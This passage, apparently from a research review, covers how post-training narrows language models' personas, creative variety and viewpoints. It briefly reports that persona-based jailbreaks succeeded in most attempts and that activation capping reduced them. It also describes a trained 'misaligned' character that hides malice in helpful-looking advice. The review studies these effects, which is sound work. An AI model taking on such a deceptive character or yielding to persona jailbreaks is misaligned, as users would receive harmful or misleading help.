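Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis taken from the instruction-tuned versions. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so they gave it openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each at every steering strength. As they steered further towards the Assistant, the speakers more often had supportive professions such as therapist or consultant and described themselves as friendly, kind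 or helpful. Mentions of a religious purpose became rarer. This supports the claim that post-training builds the Assistant from characters that already exist, but it doesn't show how much of the other characters remains afterwards.

### How far models drift

Other personas can even survive by default, appearing when nobody asks for them. Lu and colleagues had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. All three target models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing. They moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems as if with a therapist, or pressed the model about its own nature.

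The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. The models were mostly responding to what the user had just written, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. Practical questions tended to keep them in the Assistant's region.

Persona-based jailbreaks, which instruct a model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests, succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts. Without such instructions, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues tested activation capping on Qwen and Llama. This method pushes activations back whenever they fall below the Assistant's typical value on the axis, and it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four benchmarks. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers"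 a model to the Assistant.

### Training in a different character

A developer can also replace the default character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained 11 characters into three small instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, devoted to human flourishing, and misaligned (hiding malice in advice that looks helpful).

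The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while playing the character, and the small model answered the same prompts in its usual way. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. Finally, the researchers trained it on these texts with SFT.

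The new characters were more persistent than ones created by a system prompt. When instructed to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, models with prompted characters often reverted to the usual helpful assistant, while models with trained characters mostly stayed in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model wrote the second. A classifier then predicted the character from the second answer. It scored between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for the fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only with DPO.

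Prompts could already bring out these characters, so the training mainly moved them from surviving on request to surviving by default. It is weaker evidence that they survived in recoverable form, because Maiya and colleagues used thousands of examples, many from a different model, and did not train a model that lacked the characters for comparison. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. All three models may have already had a similar loving character for the training to select, or the same examples may have taught it to each of them.

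Giving a model a new character doesn't necessarily change what it will do. In examples from Maiya and colleagues, a user wanted to buy steroids, and the sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own manner. The misaligned character changed Llama more, lowering its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67% to 54%, perhaps because the character's written statements called for subtly misleading answers.

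### Asking for several answers at once

The fourth view predicts that a well-chosen prompt can restore variety without further training. Zhang and colleagues proposed one, called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. According to their theory, a model that has collapsed under typicality bias returns the most typical response to whatever prompt it receives. A request for one joke should therefore produce a stock joke, while a request for a distribution should produce a varied set that resembles what the model learned in pretraining.

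They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt. Semantic diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with ordinary prompts. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
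|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, requesting several at once accounts for nearly all of the gain. For poems and stories, the probabilities account for most of it.

The best-known result from this work is that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but this figure comes from one family of models and one task. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, write poems at each stage of post-training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, the latter being 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout post-training.

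Much of the variety in these tasks can therefore still be produced by asking for it. It is less certain that this variety comes from the base model. The answers in a batch are not independent, because the first four jokes are in the model's context when it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them. A model could raise its score this way with poems that the base model would rarely have written. A test with US states gives more direct evidence that the variety comes from the base model. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out for each state's name, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the names appear in a large pretraining dataset, although a list of familiar names is a much easier case than a poem.

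### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that this kind of survival can be narrow. They instructed GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, one answer at a time. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it for the distribution, it gave 70% for A and 30% for B.

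Over five such tasks, the average error, again the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and 0.52 when it sampled. Prompts that named the bias or gave the model a sampling procedure to follow reduced the sampling error only to 0.43 at best. Raising the temperature could not correct the error either, because on some tasks the model preferred one answer so strongly that the correction required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

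The contrast is less striking than it looks because the model could copy the target from the prompt. The survey experiment is a better test because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an error of 0.46 against the real responses, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked in a single request for the distribution of answers among the population.

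When asked a question 50 times with the same described person, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Real people who share a demographic description still disagree. The model could still adopt a persona on request, but its answers no longer reflected the variety among people who fit that persona. Reordering the options, rephrasing the question and moving the description within the prompt restored some of that variety and reduced the error to 0.36. These changes did more than add noise, because they also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real ones.

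Post-training causes much of the sampling error. In three families of models, the error on a similar set of tasks was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned versions, though all three base models failed on the two hardest targets. In OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code did no worse than its base model, so additional training does not by itself increase the error.

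These results are a problem for a researcher who simulates a population one person at a time, but a novelist who wants ten different drafts can get them all from one request.

### One kind of advice

A model may also fail to reply in the manner a situation calls for. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit and sorted the replies into five personas. The Healer comforts and the Stoic challenges, both constructively. The Enabler is the failed version of the Healer, and the Doomer is the failed version of the Stoic. The Technician gives neutral, practical help. A persona here is the manner of one reply, so a single Assistant could use all five.

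An automatic judge classed 46% of the human replies as Healer, compared with 91% to 99.8% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of personas was 3.87 for humans and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. On a related set of requests, the Healer's share in a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after SFT and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% after RLVR. The Stoic persona therefore does not survive by default.

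Constructive challenge barely passes the test of survival on request. When a constructive challenge was the right response, the finished Olmo 3 model produced one at least once in six attempts in only 8% of cases. Kumar and colleagues then gave the model guidance drawn from the human reply, either ratings of that reply's manner or a reconstructed rationale for it. On a matched set of 77 cases, the success rate rose to 22–23%.

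The model's activations seem to contain more information than its replies show. A simple classifier using the activations just before the reply recognised 75% of the cases that called for a Stoic, while the model replied as a Stoic in 5% of them. This gap is weaker evidence of hidden judgement than it appears, because across all the kinds of advice, a classifier given only the numerical encoding of the input words was nearly as accurate as one given the activations (60% against 65%).

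Further training restored the missing manner, but the choice of examples mattered. SFT on the human replies raised the effective number of personas to the human level, a full recovery by that measure of diversity. But where the human replied as a Stoic, the model replied as a Doomer 57% to 68% of the time, and people with experience giving advice usually ranked the original model higher.

Kumar and colleagues had more success with SFT on 1,825 examples that the model had written itself, some with guidance. They chose the examples whose manner was closest to the human reply, and followed SFT with reinforcement learning for quality. In cases that a classifier flagged as calling for a challenge, the model gave one 19% of the time before SFT, 50% after it and 61% after reinforcement learning. Because the model had written the examples, SFT mostly increased how often it did something it could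 already do. This is the clearest case here of a behaviour that passes the test of survival in recoverable form.

In 56% of the comparisons in a second study, raters expected the retrained model's advice to help more in the long term than the original's. They did not clearly favour either model when judging which reply the person would want at the time, and they rated the retrained model's advice as slightly more likely to do harm.

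## Do common styles survive?

Raters' typicality bias and the feedback loop in reinforcement learning both push a model to keep the styles its base version used most, but in the experiments on mathematical formats, a less frequent format sometimes became dominant. Fiction is a good test of whether common styles survive, because a request for a story leaves almost everything open, and names and settings are easy to count.

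### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five versions of one bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times per version. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse" and 48.1% the word "keeper". The name Elias appeared in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Of Claude's stories, 56% had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

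At least one of eleven words (the three names, seven professions and "lighthouse") appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno picked these words because they were so common in the stories, so the figure was bound to be high. But human writers use them far less. Of 272,600 stories people posted to a writing forum on Reddit, 0.09% mention a lighthouse and 0.02% an Elias. The comparison is rough because those writers were answering many different prompts, but "lighthouse" was nearly 600 times as common in the generated stories.

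The words are also rare in the text that models learn from. Hamilton and Mimno counted them in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data they could trace. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo 3's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
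| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

In novels and pretraining fiction, Mara is the most common of the three names, followed by Elias and then Elara. Olmo 3's stories and the fiction in its post-training data both reverse that order. The gaps are wider in Olmo 3's stories, where Elara is seven times as common as Elias, than in the post-training fiction, where it is twice as common. Three names are not much evidence, but one would expect this pattern if Olmo 3 learned the names in post-training and further training then made the most common name even more dominant. "Lighthouse" doesn't fit the pattern, because it is rarer than Mara in the post-training fiction but 23 times as common as Mara in Olmo 3's stories.

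Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contain any of the eleven words. The rate is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Because the rate rises, the later stages may matter more than their small number of stories would suggest. However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair. If the rejected stories contain just as many lighthouses, the pairs don't particularly train the model to write about them. The reinforcement learning figure is even harder to interpret, because at that stage a model learns from stories it generates itself.

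Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both frequent in the post-training stories, and fall back on harmless, generic stories. Avoidance alone would not be enough, because a model that wrote the remaining kinds of story in their original proportions would have to avoid about 99.5% of the stories without the eleven words for stories with them to reach 88%.

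### What corpus counts leave open

The counts rule out the idea that models write about lighthouses because lighthouses are common in their training text. Typicality bias could still be an explanation, because it depends on how probable a response is given the prompt "Write a story", not on how often a word appears in the corpus. Few novels come after such a prompt. The text that does, such as writing exercises and perhaps stories by earlier chatbots, may have its own patterns.

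The most common setting can also be rare overall. Suppose the reference model sets 2% of its stories in a lighthouse and spreads the rest evenly over 200 other places, at about 0.5% each. If typicality bias is strong enough to raise these shares to the fourth power, the lighthouse ends up with 58% of the stories. The other places together fall from 98% to 42%, because each started with a smaller share than the lighthouse.

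The missing measurement is how often the eleven words appear at each checkpoint when the model is asked for a story. Anyone could make it with Olmo 3's public checkpoints, though the base model would need a carefully written prompt instead of a bare request. If the lighthouse were already the base model's most common setting, typicality bias would be a good explanation. A jump after SFT would suggest that the example stories were the cause, and a jump after DPO or RLVR would suggest the preferences or the feedback loop.

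### The same stories at four checkpoints

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, made a similar comparison for emotion and style, though not for names or settings. They cut off published stories partway through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. A classifier then labelled each sentence's main emotion. The table gives approximate shares of sentences by emotion for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

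| Emotion | Original authors | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Here the base model's most common style, conflict, fell from nearly half of all sentences to less than a tenth, while neutral narration went from the rarest of the three styles to the most common. Part of the change may come from the prompt, because the base model received only the story while the later versions received an instruction in chat format. Base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families showed a similar shift. On the same stories, conflict and surprise together fell from 55–68% of sentences to 33–39%.

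The variation in style from story to story was six times the human level in the base model, 0.84 times after SFT, and about half after DPO and RLVR. The prompt format cannot explain the drop after SFT, because every version after the base model used the same format. Preference fine-tuning therefore removed a good deal of the variety that SFT had left.

The final model also wrote in much the same style whatever it was continuing. Li and colleagues also used stories from a self-publishing website and from writing workshops. On their measure of distance between styles, the human sources were up to 0.61 apart, while the final model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart. Even when the prompt contained 90% of a literary story, the model did not continue in a literary style. Its continuations differed most from the stories published in *The New Yorker*, which edits its fiction heavily. This counts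 against an explanation Li and colleagues consider, that the training simply tones down excess as a good editor would. They did not ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse.

### Banning the favourite names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested whether removing a model's favourite name brings variety or only a new favourite. The study used 20 models and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most of the stories had to include five given objects. The study measured concentration as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name, which averaged 7.3%. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most frequent names was among the five that parents chose most often, according to the country's records.

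When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names, the chance of a match fell by more than three-quarters, to about 1.6%. But matches among previously uncommon names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma 3, for instance, named 44 characters Hemlock. The researchers call this the balloon effect and conclude that bans only displace the repetition, but that is too strong given the overall fall. Some of the rise would also have happened even if the models had formed no new favourites. If the banned names had belonged to half of all characters and the other names had stayed as common relative to one another, matches among those others would have quadrupled.

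The ban made names less realistic. The share of English characters whose names appear in official records fell from 52% to 20%, because the models invented names. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition. Other researchers had fine-tuned a version of Gemma to suppress overused names and phrases, but it too began to overuse new ones.

After preference fine-tuning, a model can still produce a wider range of names when asked. In another condition, the model wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. A program picked one set according to those probabilities. This reduced matches by 89%, and rejecting names that had already become frequent raised the reduction to 95%. Without that rejection step, Elara was still the most common name after Qwen 3.5 had written 209 stories, at 9% to 12%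 of characters.

Favourite names also change from one release to the next. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude for a fictional expert, using 30 prompts per version. Elena Vasquez appeared in about two-thirds of the responses from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung infer that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the name, though a change in the training data could have had the same effect. They also report that, when the nine versions were asked for a pair of experts, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in 26 responses, about twice as many as expected if the names were independent.

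Gemini 2.5 Flash used a different name, Aris Thorne, in 93% of its responses. Developers pretrain their models on broadly similar web text, so such large differences in names between companies and releases probably come from post-training. The lighthouse is harder to explain this way, because it was common in stories from all four companies' models. Raters at different companies may share a taste for such stories, or the models may have learned from one another's output, but nobody has tested either idea.

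### Variety beyond wording

Some training methods are designed to preserve variety. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025) changes DPO to give more weight to responses that differ from others to the same prompt. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that variety in emotional arcs and types of opening collapsed despite methods of this kind. Its preliminary diagnosis is that the preference data contain unstated preferences, which the model exploits and training then amplifies. If raters slightly favour stories that end in hope, for example, a reward for unusual wording does not encourage sad endings.

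Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, show that much depends on what the training rewards. They pretrained Llama 3.1 8B further on fiction, restored most of its ability to follow instructions, and then applied reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The first was for distance between sentence embeddings, and the second was for varied names and an even spread of genres, tones and narrative styles (descriptive, action or dialogue). All scores run from 0 to 1.

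| Model | Embedding distance | Variety of tone | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 0.125 | 0.345 | 0.291 |
| After further pretraining on fiction | 0.174 | 0.532 | 0.546 |
| Then rewarded for embedding distance | 0.230 | 0.360 | 0.237 |
| Then rewarded for genre, tone, style and names | 0.226 | 0.667 | 0.644 |

Rewarding embedding distance produced stories that were far apart by that measure but had lost nearly all the variety of tone and style gained from the fiction. The other, broader reward raised every score. A model is expected to improve on what it is rewarded for, so readers' ratings are more informative. Readers rated the diversity of sets of five stories from 1 to 5. They gave the model with the broader reward 3.87 and a model trained with the modified DPO 2.95, although the second had the larger embedding distance. The second model's stories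 were also poor, scoring 1.79 for quality, which may have affected how diverse they seemed.

To restore the model's ability to follow instructions, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos took the difference in weights between the published instruction-tuned model and its base model, and added part of it back. The more they added, the more reliably the model finished its stories, but the more alike the stories became. They settled on adding 60% of the difference. Plot was not among the features they rewarded, so their success with tone and style does not show that training can also restore a range of plots.

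### Styles that image models no longer paint

Developers also fine-tune image generators on human preferences, and researchers have tested whether the fine-tuned models still produce different styles on request. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image model FLUX.1 Dev against HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. They then asked for pictures in 27 named styles, such as Rococo and Pointillism.

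The study matched each generated picture to the real painting closest to it in style and counted how many different paintings were matched. From that count, it estimated what share of the collection the model could match if it generated unlimited pictures, then divided that share by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 means the model covers as wide a range of styles as the real paintings do.

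| Model | Style coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev before fine-tuning | 0.179 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.253 | 0.343 |

The two methods that raised the reward most, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, reduced the range of styles, Flow-GRPO by three-quarters. People who compared the pictures picked the original model as best for variety of style in 18.2% of cases and Flow-GRPO in only 8.6%. The prompts named the style, so the tuned models had become worse at producing a requested style, rather than only changing their default style.

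Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of styles to the reward model's bias toward smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, it gave a high score to an oily, overworked image although the prompt specified minimalism. Their method, D²-Align, first learns a correction to the reward and then trains the image model on the corrected reward. It widened the range of styles and still raised the reward. However, the correction may not fully explain this result. D²-Align and SRPO trained the image model for 20 steps, while the two methods that lost styles trained it for 300. Steps are not equivalent across methods, but a model that has changed less would probably keep more of its range.

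The results fit the view that a style survives because the reward favours it. Chen and colleagues did not measure which style FLUX.1 Dev used most when the prompt didn't specify one, so the glossy look may also have been its most common style from the start.

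## Viewpoints: a new default or a lost ability?

An assistant that answers every question about eating meat with the same even-handed paragraph may still be able to argue as a rancher would when a user asks. If it can't, post-training has removed an ability as well as changing the model's default.

Early studies mostly examined finished models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with public opinion polls. Such a comparison shows how far a model's answers are from a population's, but not which stage of training moved them there. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked models' answers through post-training.

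### Stances settle during SFT

They started from four base models with three to eight billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on eleven topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from a collection written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o classified five answers to each question as supporting, neutral or opposed, and its labels agreed with human judgement in 92 of 100 sampled cases.

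The answers changed early in SFT. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the rise came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supporting share by 15 points.

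These shifts follow the training data. Among the examples related to the eleven topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. Much of the neutrality the models learned was therefore a habit of declining to answer. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions were a side effect.

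Preference fine-tuning usually changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so they contain little information about which opinion to express. On climate change, SimPO still raised the share of supporting answers by 27 points, so the paper's description of the change as minimal is too strong for some topics.

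### Preference pairs that take opposite sides

The researchers tested whether the algorithms or the data were responsible by having a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that took the preferred stance for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

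| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |

Preference fine-tuning can therefore change a model's stance when the pairs differ in stance, but how much it changes depends heavily on the algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO changes stance less because it stops widening the preferred response's lead once that lead reaches a set margin. They also conclude that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance that SFT has made rare. This holds for immigration but not for abortion, where opposing answers rose by 90 points.

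They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. That is probably not the only reason, because PPO had large effects on models after SFT on Alpaca. When opposing answers were the preferred ones in the training data, their share rose by 37 points on immigration and 54 points on economic policy. (The paper prints identical figures for Llama and Qwen here, so at least one set is probably wrong.) PPO also has few opposing answers to reward when a model nearly always answers neutrally, whereas DPO learns from the supplied pairs. DPO's learning rate was also twenty times that of the other two algorithms, which may explain part of the contrast.

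All these measurements concern default behaviour. A model that opposes abortion in nearly every answer might still argue for the other side if a user asked it to.

### Training towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured both the default and the response to such a request, using 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, or acceptance of hierarchy versus equal standing. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which separates people who want predictability from those who tolerate uncertainty.

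For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made twelve runs per method. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They then tested the models on 1,536 questions they had kept out of training, including every question about work or family.

The tests measured three things:

- The default is the action that the model chooses when the prompt names no side.
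- A question is steerable if the model chooses the matching action when told to follow one side, and again when told to follow the other.
- A question is recognised if the model can pick out the matching action from a description of each side, without having to adopt either.

The steering prompt was forceful. It told the model to follow the stated principle without exception, even against its own preference.

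SFT on Llama 3.1 raised the trained side's share of default answers from an average of 50% to 100%. It reduced steerability from 88% of questions to 0.9%, and recognition from 76% to 11%. The results were almost the same for work and family, so the models had learned to favour one side of a value and not just particular answers.

With DPO, a developer can give a model a strong default on a question of values and leave most of its steerability, the ability to take the other side, intact. Dierking and colleagues tested this with different penalty weights. They define β as the inverse of the weight, so the values here are converted to make β the weight itself. With a heavy penalty (β = 2), the model took the trained side by default almost every time, and steerability stayed above 80%. With a light penalty (β = 0.05), steerability fell below 25%.

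Under RLHF, the trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 92% at β = 0.001. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions to imitate raters who disagree, the trained side's share at β = 0.001 was still 93%. The reward model had already lost the minority's preferences, applying the majority's preference to nearly every question, including most of those whose training labels favoured the minority. Minority preferences can also vanish at the optimum when the reward model is perfect. In this experiment, however, each question had only one label, so the reward model could not learn that people might disagree about the same question. When the researchers reversed 45% of the labels, the trained side's share was 70%.

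### Recognising the other side

When a model fails to follow an instruction, it may be able to identify the required answer but not give it, or it may be unable to identify it. Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the required answer. They conclude that the loss of steerability mostly accompanies this inability, and that refusal accounts for a small share of the loss.

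A habit of choosing one kind of action could also explain the low recognition scores, even if the models still had the knowledge they needed. A model that guessed which action fitted which description would get both descriptions right about a quarter of the time. The trained Llama models managed 11%, so they were not guessing. They must often have chosen the trained side's action whichever side the prompt described. SFT had rewarded this choice more than 1,300 times in each run, and the recognition prompts use the same kind of question with the same two options.

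Recognition also wasn't necessary for steering before the training. Llama 3.1 initially failed to recognise 24% of the questions but was steerable on 88%, so it could follow both sides on at least half of those it didn't recognise.

To test the connection, Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models with SFT on only recognition questions, with both sides represented equally. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95% on held-out questions. Most of the gain came after a few updates. The default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. That share fell to 35% in one of the twelve runs but hardly changed in most.

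By the three tests of survival, the opposing view barely survived on request, at least in this format, but it did survive in recoverable form. The recovery extended to work and family, which neither round of training had covered, and the models could originally take both sides. These results are much better evidence that the view had become inaccessible than that it had been erased.

It is weaker evidence that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so training on one could transfer directly to the other. They also did not compare this training with other training in which the favoured action is sometimes wrong. That might break the habit just as well without teaching recognition.

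### Answers in the model's own words

The same models did much better when they could write an answer instead of choosing one. GPT-5.6-Luna rated the written answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the side in question. The table shows Llama 3.1's ratings through SFT, which used only multiple-choice questions.

| | Before | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
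|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions steerable | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Written default, agreement with trained side | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Written answer when told to take the opposing side, agreement with that side | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

By the end of training, the models could follow both sides on only 0.9% of questions when they had to choose an option. When the researchers removed the options and told the models to take the opposing side, their answers still favoured that side on average, but less clearly than before training, so they had lost some steerability. The 0.9% figure greatly exaggerates the loss that a user who asked for an essay would notice. In GPT-4.1 mini, written steerability stayed high through most of SFT and declined only at the last two checkpoints.

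The written answers after RLHF are some evidence against the idea that models lose more steerability the further they move from the starting model. Average agreement with the requested side fell from 6.28 to between 4.3 and 5.5 by the end of training. Models with a heavy penalty for moving away from the starting model were among the least steerable, scoring 4.31 at β = 0.1, compared with 5.38 at β = 0.001.

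One reason may be that the researchers computed the reward and the penalty only from the relative probabilities of the two option sentences. This objective does not stop the model from moving probability to other text, whereas the penalty in ordinary RLHF applies to everything the model writes. At β = 0.1, the probability that the model would begin its reply with A or B, as the test prompt required, fell from over 90% to 13%, and the judge rejected 31% of the written answers as malformed. Part of the damage in these runs was therefore general rather than a loss of particular viewpoints.

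The poor formatting does not explain the main SFT result, because steerability was no higher than 0.9% even in the six runs where Llama still put at least 80% of its probability on the two letters. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately tested an extreme case, training on one side of one value for three passes through the data. Commercial post-training mixes many goals, and much of it rewards models for following instructions, which should help protect steerability.

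### Political and religious questions

Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment on questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For politics, they kept questions on which more than 65% of very liberal Democrats chose one answer and more than 65% of very conservative Republicans chose the opposite one. For religion, they applied the same rule to atheists and Protestants.

| | Politics, recognised | Politics, steerable | Religion, recognised | Religion, steerable |
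|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 46% | 14% | 42% |
| After one-sided SFT | 33% | 31% | 19% | 32% |
| After recognition training | 64% | 66% | 78% | 78% |

One-sided training again produced a strong default (93% for politics and 89% for religion), which recognition training barely changed. Steerability fell during SFT while recognition rose, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the loss of steerability on these questions. The political result is more reliable because the religious test had only 50 questions.

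The first row shows that before this training, Llama 3.1 already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions and could follow both groups on fewer than half. Recognition training left the model more steerable than it had been at the start, so here the training probably taught it something new as well as restoring what it had lost.

### Choosing how often each view appears

Recognition training leaves the narrow default in place. For questions where a developer wants several views to appear without being asked for, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies a target q, which states how often each view should appear, and training maximises

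E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) − λ · KL( p ‖ q )

where p is the distribution of views in the model's answers and λ is the weight of the new penalty. The first two terms are the usual objective. At the optimum, the share of each view s is

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+λ)) · q(s)^(λ/(β+λ))

where p_RLHF is the share that the view would have at the optimum of the usual objective. The result is a compromise between that share and the target. Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce one view in 97% of answers and another in 3%, and the developer wants an even split. If λ equals β, the shares become 85% and 15%. If λ is nine times β, they become 59% and 41%. The new penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the proportions stay as ordinary RLHF would have them, so the method still favours the better-scoring arguments for each side.

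In ordinary RLHF, a view whose best answer earns less reward disappears as β approaches zero, but it keeps a share if λ is held fixed. If the target is an even split and the two views' best answers differ by 0.2 in reward, the split approaches 55 to 45 when λ is 1 and 98 to 2 when λ is 0.05. The guarantee therefore means little unless the developer chooses a large enough λ.

Estimating the mix of views for every prompt would take too many samples, so the practical version pools the answers to all relevant prompts. A language model decides which prompts are relevant and rates where each answer falls between the two sides. Pooling makes the objective much weaker, because the model being trained could meet a target of an even split by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who asked a single question many times would then still see only one view.

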